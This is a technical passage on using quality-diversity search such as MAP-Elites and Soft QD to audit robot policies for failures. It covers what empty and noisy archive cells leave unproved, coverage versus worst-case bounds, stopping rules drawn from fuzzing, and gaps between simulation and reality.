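### Searching without cells

Methods with learned axes reduce hundreds or thousands of numbers to a few because the number of cells multiplies with every added axis. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, get rid of the cells. In Soft QD, each solution counts for its own position in the descriptor space and, to a lesser degree, for the area around it. The value at a point *b* is

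*v*(*b*) = the largest of *f*_*n* · exp(−‖*b* − *b*_*n*‖² / 2σ²)

where *f*_*n* is the quality of solution *n*, *b*_*n* is its position and σ sets how far its influence reaches. The search tries to maximise the total of *v* over the whole space. That total is hard to calculate, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler lower bound:

Σ *f*_*n* − Σ √(*f*_*i* · *f*_*j*) · exp(−‖*b*_*i* − *b*_*j*‖² / γ²)

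Here γ is a width, unrelated to the discount in AutoQD. The first sum rewards quality, and the second sum, over all pairs, penalises solutions that are close together. Two solutions of quality 1 together score 2 if they are far apart and 1 if they coincide.

In tests with 4, 8 and 16 descriptors, the best cell-based methods did slightly better than SQUAD with 4, and SQUAD did best with 16. The archives had 10,000 cells, enough to divide each descriptor's range into ten intervals when there are 4 descriptors, but fewer than two when there are 16. On a task of generating varied pictures of a film-noir detective, with 7 descriptors, SQUAD's QD-score was more than six times that of the best cell-based method.

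Zhao and colleagues suggest that Soft QD could let a search use all of a robot model's activations. This would keep the half of the variance that they now discard, but it would not recover information that the activations never contained.

Removing the cells would not keep the foot injury in the results of the hospital example either. Suppose that *f* measures how bad a scenario is, with 1 for the wall scrape and 0.5 for the injury, and that the two have identical descriptors. Together they are worth 1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.79, while the scrape alone is worth 1, so the search would do better without the injury. More descriptors might separate the two, but *f* would still be wrong because it ranks a scrape above an injury.

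For now, SQUAD is also unsuitable for most audits. It requires a measure of how a small change in each setting changes the score and the descriptors, which a black-box simulator does not provide. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that fixed cells can be restrictive, and describes the same requirement for SQUAD. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis leave extending SQUAD to reinforcement learning for future work.

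### When nobody can name the axis

Suppose an archive built on activations has a cluster of failures where the second component is above 2. A monitor could calculate that component while the robot is running and stop the robot when the value exceeds 2. But a hospital could not use it to decide which corridors are safe, as it could if the axis were corridor width. Empty regions are also hard to interpret, because nobody can say what kind of situation is missing from them.

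Outsiders also can't object to descriptors they can't interpret. A nurse who sees axes for corridor width and walking speed can ask about children, wheelchairs or wet floors. If the axes are two principal components, the nurse can't tell what has been left out, and the omission is likely to remain.

Retraining also changes the network's activations, so a cell defined by them no longer means the same thing before and after a repair. A developer can avoid this by continuing to calculate the descriptors with the old network, or by using a surface like that of Betten and colleagues.

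A tester can partly interpret the learned axes afterwards by replaying the failures, measuring features that people can name, and checking which of them correlate with the axes. It may be better still to search with learned axes and then sort the log into a second grid with named axes for reporting. AutoQD's scores on the hand-designed grids suggest that a search can fill a named grid well without using its axes. That evidence comes from searches for good policies, though, and nobody seems to have tried this approach on audit scenarios.

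## What empty and noisy cells leave unproved

An archive with named axes lets an auditor see which situations are missing. If no test put a fast walker in a narrow corridor, the cell for that combination is blank. But a blank cell could have several causes, and a filled cell is weaker evidence than it looks, especially when the same scenario can end differently between runs.

### Why a cell stays empty

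If the lunar lander's cell for fast impacts on the left is still empty after the last test, the policy may always brake before it comes down on that side. In that case no push would fill the cell, and the gap is good news. Perhaps only an invalid scenario would fill it, such as a push of 1,500 units when the tester has ruled out anything above 1,000. Or perhaps a push of (−700, −450) would crash the craft there, but the search never tried it.

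In all three cases, the archive stores nothing for the cell, so the cases look the same. More searching resolves the question only if a later test fills the cell. Another 10,000 tests that miss it would not rule out any of the three explanations.

Other evidence sometimes explains why a cell is empty. Most cells in the Cassie archive could never be filled, because five shares have to add up to one. Testers rarely have such a rule for touchdown speed, which depends on the policy as well as on physics. If a second policy hits the ground fast on the left, physics allows it, but the tested policy may still never do it.

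Invalid scenarios are easier to identify if the tester keeps a record of them. Nikolaidis gives the example of a kitchen scene with the pot out of the robot's reach. If the search repairs such a scene, as Q-DEG does, the repaired scene may belong in a different cell, which leaves the original cell empty. When the axes describe the scene, a tester can work out which cell each scene belongs in before repairing the scene, and mark the cells that received only invalid ones. When the axes describe behaviour, the tester would have to run the invalid scene first.

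Testers of ordinary software have the same difficulty. Many parts of a real program are unreachable whatever the input, and in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) call determining how much code is reachable an open problem. Existing estimates tend to be too low. The same error in an audit would make an archive look nearly complete when many of its empty cells could still be filled.

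### How thinly the tests are spread

Mazouni and colleagues ran 5,000 tests on a grid of 2,500 cells, an average of two per cell. If the tests fell evenly and at random, about 338 cells would still get none and another 677 would get only one. Filling every cell would take about 21,000 tests on average. Real tests crowd into some regions, so more cells stay empty and filling them all takes even more tests.

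Q-DEG's archive is sparser still. Its 3,200 runs, at four per scene, cover 800 scenes for 10,000 cells. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the ten tasks share these runs. If they do, and each task has its own grid, each grid gets 80 scenes and at least 99.2% of its cells stay empty. If each task instead has 3,200 runs and all ten share one grid, the 8,000 scenes could fill at most 80% of the cells.

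Testing every cell quickly becomes impractical as axes are added. Ten intervals on each of six axes make a million cells. If each simulation takes two minutes, as in the package-labelling task, running one test per cell in sequence would take almost four years.

A tester can use wider intervals instead. Three intervals per axis give 729 cells, which 5,000 tests might well fill, but each elite then represents a third of the range on every axis. Redrawing the grid can therefore raise coverage from a few per cent to nearly 100% without any new tests.

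### High coverage and the worst unfilled cell

Even if an archive covers 96% of its cells and the developer has repaired every failure in it, more than 4% of the danger may remain. Shihab and Afrin (2026) explain why in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They used MAP-Elites to attack models that score the steps of a language model's reasoning, but their argument about coverage applies to any archive.

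One experiment ran MAP-Elites on a made-up grid of 576 cells, where the severity of the worst failure in each cell was known on a scale from 0 to 1. At several points during the search, the severity of every filled cell was reduced to almost zero, as if a developer had repaired everything found so far.

| Tests | Cells filled | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
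| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |

At 96% coverage, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. A better formula could not turn the coverage percentage into a limit on the worst case, because even a single unfilled cell could contain the most severe failure.

Coverage does limit average severity. If 96% of cells have a severity of at most 0.0167, the average over the grid cannot exceed about 0.056, even if every other cell has the maximum severity. But this requires a proven limit for each repaired cell, which Shihab and Afrin had only because they made up the grid. They therefore distinguish the share of cells the search has tested, the share where it found a failure, and the share with a proven upper limit on severity. When an audit report gives only one coverage figure, it is nearly always the share tested.

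They also derive what a worst-case guarantee would need:

worst severity ≤ ε + *L* · *r*

Here ε is the highest severity among the tested scenarios, *r* is the greatest distance from any possible scenario to the nearest tested one, and *L* is the most that severity can change per unit of distance.

For the lander, a sweep of 70 by 70 pushes puts every push within about 21 units of a tested one. If the return could change by at most one point per unit, an untested push could return at most about 21 points less than its nearest tested neighbour. But a crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100, and two almost identical pushes can lead to these different outcomes, so there is no finite limit *L* on the change in return per unit. A score such as the craft's largest tilt may change more smoothly, but contact with the ground can make it jump too.

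The distance *r* is also hard to keep small when a scenario has many settings. Zhao and colleagues vary 25 settings, and even splitting each range in half produces about 34 million boxes.

### A filled cell without a failure

The worst scenario in a cell is at least as bad as the cell's elite, but a safe elite sets no limit on how much worse it could be. If 10% of the scenarios in a cell end in a crash, two random tests will both miss the crashes 81% of the time. Even if half of them do, both tests will miss 25% of the time.

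To say how often scenarios in a cell fail, a tester needs fresh random scenarios from that cell. If *n* of them all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the cell's failure rate is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on a cell's failure rate is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. A bound of 5% takes 59 clean tests per cell, or 147,500 for a grid of 2,500 cells. About 125 of those bounds could still be wrong, since each has up to a 5% chance of error. Each cell needs 211 clean tests, or about 530,000 for the grid, to give 95% confidence that all 2,500 bounds hold at once. Mutated scenarios from the search do not count towards these totals.

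A developer who only wants to know whether a repair worked can run a new search. Shihab and Afrin count a cell as repaired only if a search from fresh starting points fails to break it again. They add that even this result is evidence and does not prove an upper limit.

### What a few clean runs are worth

So far each scenario has had one fixed outcome. With wind, sensor noise or a policy that picks actions partly at random, each scenario has a failure rate of its own, and the same formula applies to repeated runs of it:

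| Clean runs of one scenario | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Q-DEG uses four runs per scene. Even if all four succeed, the robot may therefore still fail half the time in that scene. The Cassie study uses 20 runs per terrain, and even 20 runs without a fall cannot rule out a fall rate of one in eight.

However, repeating one scenario doesn't measure how often the policy fails in neighbouring scenarios. A tester who has 100 runs for a cell and cares about the cell as a whole should run 100 different random scenarios once each, so that the 3% bound applies to the cell. Repeats make sense for a scenario that matters individually, such as one the robot will meet every day.

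### Elites that were only unlucky

Noise can also fill an archive with flukes, as it probably did to some extent with TiZero's football positions.

Suppose 50 scenarios compete for a cell, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and the tester runs each four times. The chance that a given scenario fails at least three of its four runs is 0.37%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.9963^50, or 17%. In an archive with 100 such cells, about 17 would show a measured failure rate of 75% or more, even though every scenario's true rate is 10%. On average, the winner of a cell would have a measured failure rate of 53%.

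Although this error makes the policy look worse than it is, it isn't always on the safe side, because a false alarm can push a real weakness out of the archive. If the same cell also receives a scenario with a true failure rate of 60%, then in about 23% of cases at least one of the 50 harmless scenarios will do strictly worse in its four runs and take the cell. The developer then investigates a harmless scenario and never sees the one that usually fails.

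Noise in the descriptors lets one erratic scenario, or close copies of it, fill several cells. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) cites earlier work which found that MAP-Elites favours such entries because they spread easily. An auditor could therefore mistake one unpredictable scenario for several different weaknesses.

Flageat and Cully were searching for good policies rather than failures, so a lucky result made a policy look better than it was. They compared MAP-Elites with a version that fills the same grid from purely random candidates. On a simulated two-legged walker, the random version's archive was more reproducible when they reran its policies. MAP-Elites keeps testing small variations of the policies it has stored, until one gets a lucky result that later candidates cannot beat.

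### Ways to handle noise, and what they take

In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) call the archive that a noisy search returns "illusory". To measure its true quality, they rerun every entry 512 times and sort the entries into a new grid by their median results. For a full archive of 2,500 cells, this would take 1.28 million runs, 256 times the budget that produced the lander archives.

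An auditor should score each scenario by the share of runs that fail, or by the average of the worst tenth of runs, instead of the median. If a scenario ends in a crash 40% of the time, its median run is safe, and the corrected archive would show no problem.

Several methods deal with noise during the search:

| Method | How it uses runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Runs every new candidate many times, often 32 | Tries far fewer candidates |
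| Adaptive sampling | Reruns an elite whenever a newcomer challenges it | Hard to run in parallel |
| Archive sampling | Reruns the whole archive in every round | Too many runs for large archives |
| Deep grid | Runs each candidate once, but keeps many per cell | Struggles when noise moves entries between cells |
| Extract-ME | Spends a quarter of its runs on stored entries | Tries a quarter fewer candidates |

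Flageat and Cully found that fixed sampling, the obvious choice, produced smaller archives than other methods on two of their four tasks. They suspect that it rejects unreliable early candidates that could have led to better ones.

A deep grid needs no reruns because it treats the many entries in a cell as if they were repeated samples of one another. A new entry can replace any of them, even one that scored higher, so no lucky result stays forever. This method worked best on three of the four tasks, but archive sampling was clearly better on the hardest, a four-legged robot controlled by a neural network.

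Extract-ME, which Flageat and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a compromise. In each round it takes some entries out of the archive, reruns them, and considers them for a place again alongside the new candidates. The highest-ranked entries in each cell are the most likely to be rerun. With 1,024 runs per round, Extract-ME at least matched the best earlier method on every task and beat it on the four-legged robot. Archive sampling could not run within that budget on two of the tasks, because rerunning two entries in each of 1,024 cells would have taken 2,048 runs per round.

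These experiments all collected good policies, and some of their rules would do harm in an audit. Adaptive sampling discards an entry that lands outside its usual cell too often, which suits someone who wants a robot to do the same thing every time. In an audit, the same rule could discard a scenario in which the robot usually delivers the medicine but sometimes falls down the stairs.

Extract-ME also adds new results to the old ones, so an entry's score still includes some of the chance failures that got it into the archive. If a scenario with a true failure rate of 10% got in by failing three of four runs and then fails two of 20 reruns, its combined failure rate is 21%, compared with 10% for the reruns alone. Whichever search method is used, an auditor should therefore rerun the failing elites at the end and report only the new results. Rerunning 100 elites 20 times each takes 2,000 runs,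 which is practical in most simulators. The reruns cannot recover a weakness already displaced by a scenario that scored high by chance, so the auditor also needs the log of everything run during the search.

### When to stop searching

According to Nikolaidis, a search usually stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the archive reaches a target for quality and coverage. A tester could also stop when the archive stops growing. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues mention a similar approach for software, for example stopping once a tool covers fewer than 10 new branches of the program in 15 minutes.

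A plateau can mean that the archive has filled every cell it can, or that the search is stuck. In Flageat and Cully's experiments with the largest budget on the four-legged robot, a deep grid with repeated sampling levelled off soonest, but its final archive was poor. A tester who stopped at the first plateau would have been most confident in one of the weaker searches. Coverage can also keep rising without the search finding the worst danger. In Shihab and Afrin's made-up grid, the search raised coverage from 55% to 82% without reaching the worst remaining cell.

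Statistics offers a more principled rule. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next test will find something new:

number of cells hit exactly once / number of tests

If 200 cells have each received exactly one of 5,000 random tests, the estimated chance that the next test lands in an empty cell is 200/5,000, or 4%. The estimate works because any of the 5,000 tests could have come last, and 200 of them would then have landed in an empty cell, since no other test landed in the same cell.

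*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to software fuzzing. If the chance of finding anything new is tiny, the chance of finding a new bug, which Böhme calls the *residual risk*, must be at least as small.

Böhme's framework counts each bug as a separate discovery, which causes a problem when an auditor applies it to a MAP-Elites archive. A new kind of crash may fall in a cell that already has an entry, so the chance of opening a new cell can be zero while serious failures remain undiscovered. The auditor could count each combination of cell and outcome as a separate item, but must then be able to name the outcomes in advance.

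The estimate also reflects how the tests were chosen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that a fuzzer's figures reflect the tool's randomness, while beta testers' reports reflect how people use the program. The paper recommends the estimate as a cautious upper bound for release decisions, but it is cautious only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate fell below the true risk in almost half of the trials.

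The most serious problem is that the formula assumes every test comes from the same distribution, while a guided search keeps changing what it tries. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error *adaptive bias*. They found that estimators built for unguided testing substantially understate the risk once the tool learns from its results. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the tool for orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimate.

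Later corrections have not solved this. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators on eight programs with an adaptive fuzzer. One was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on a logarithmic average. The other two, including their own improved version, were too high by factors of about 70 and 30. Overestimating is safer, but an estimate 30 times too high is little help in deciding when to stop testing.

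Another proposal is to keep sampling until as many items have been seen exactly once as exactly twice. If all items are equally common, the number still missing is then no larger than the number seen once. The 5,000 tests on 2,500 cells reach this point if each test is equally likely to land in any cell, with about 677 cells hit once, 677 hit twice and 338 empty.

Suppose that 1,000 cells are common and the other 1,500 each come up once in a million tests. After about 2,000 tests, roughly 270 cells will have one hit and 270 will have two, while more than 1,600 will still be empty. Attanayake and colleagues plan to check the rule on real programs and on artificial ones whose reachable code is known, but their February 2026 report contains no results.

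An auditor can avoid most of these problems by separating the search from the measurement. Once the search has stopped, the archive no longer changes, so the auditor can draw fresh scenarios from the distribution expected in use and count how many land in empty cells. If none of 300 do, those cells together account for less than 1% of episodes, with 95% confidence, however the search chose its tests. This shows that the robot will seldom be in the empty cells, but not that they are safe.

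### From the simulator to the world

These bounds apply only to the simulator. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system for simulating factory work, lists what a simulation must get right for its results to mean much: whether a part fits into a tight pocket, whether a grip holds, and whether the motors can supply enough force. If simulated rubber grips a little better than real rubber, a whole region of the archive may contain episodes that are safe in simulation but would end with a dropped part in the factory. Running more simulated tests would narrow the bounds without correcting this error.

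Testers usually replay some of the discovered failures on a real machine, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did with their robot arm. This exposes false alarms but not the more dangerous error, a scenario that is safe in the simulator and harmful outside it. To find such scenarios, testers also have to run some of the *successful* ones on the real machine. If 20 randomly chosen successes all go well, up to 14% of all the successful scenarios could still fail in reality. Real trials are slow and can damage the robot, so few audits will run enough of them to get that figure much lower.

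A cell may also be empty because of the simulator's limits, since a combination that is impossible in simulation may be possible in a real building. If the simulated motors never heat up, no scenario will contain an arm weakened by an hour of lifting, and that cell will stay empty however long the search runs.

Resets cause a similar gap. An audit normally starts every episode from a fresh scene, while a working robot starts each job from whatever the last one left behind. A part it dropped an hour earlier may now be under its wheels. Holiday Robotics has built seven simulated factory tasks that run for hours without a reset, but has not yet used them to compare policies. Small failure rates add up over runs that long. If jobs are independent, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. Without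 resets, though, the outcome of one job may depend on the last, in which case the single-job rate is not enough to calculate the chance of an unbroken run.
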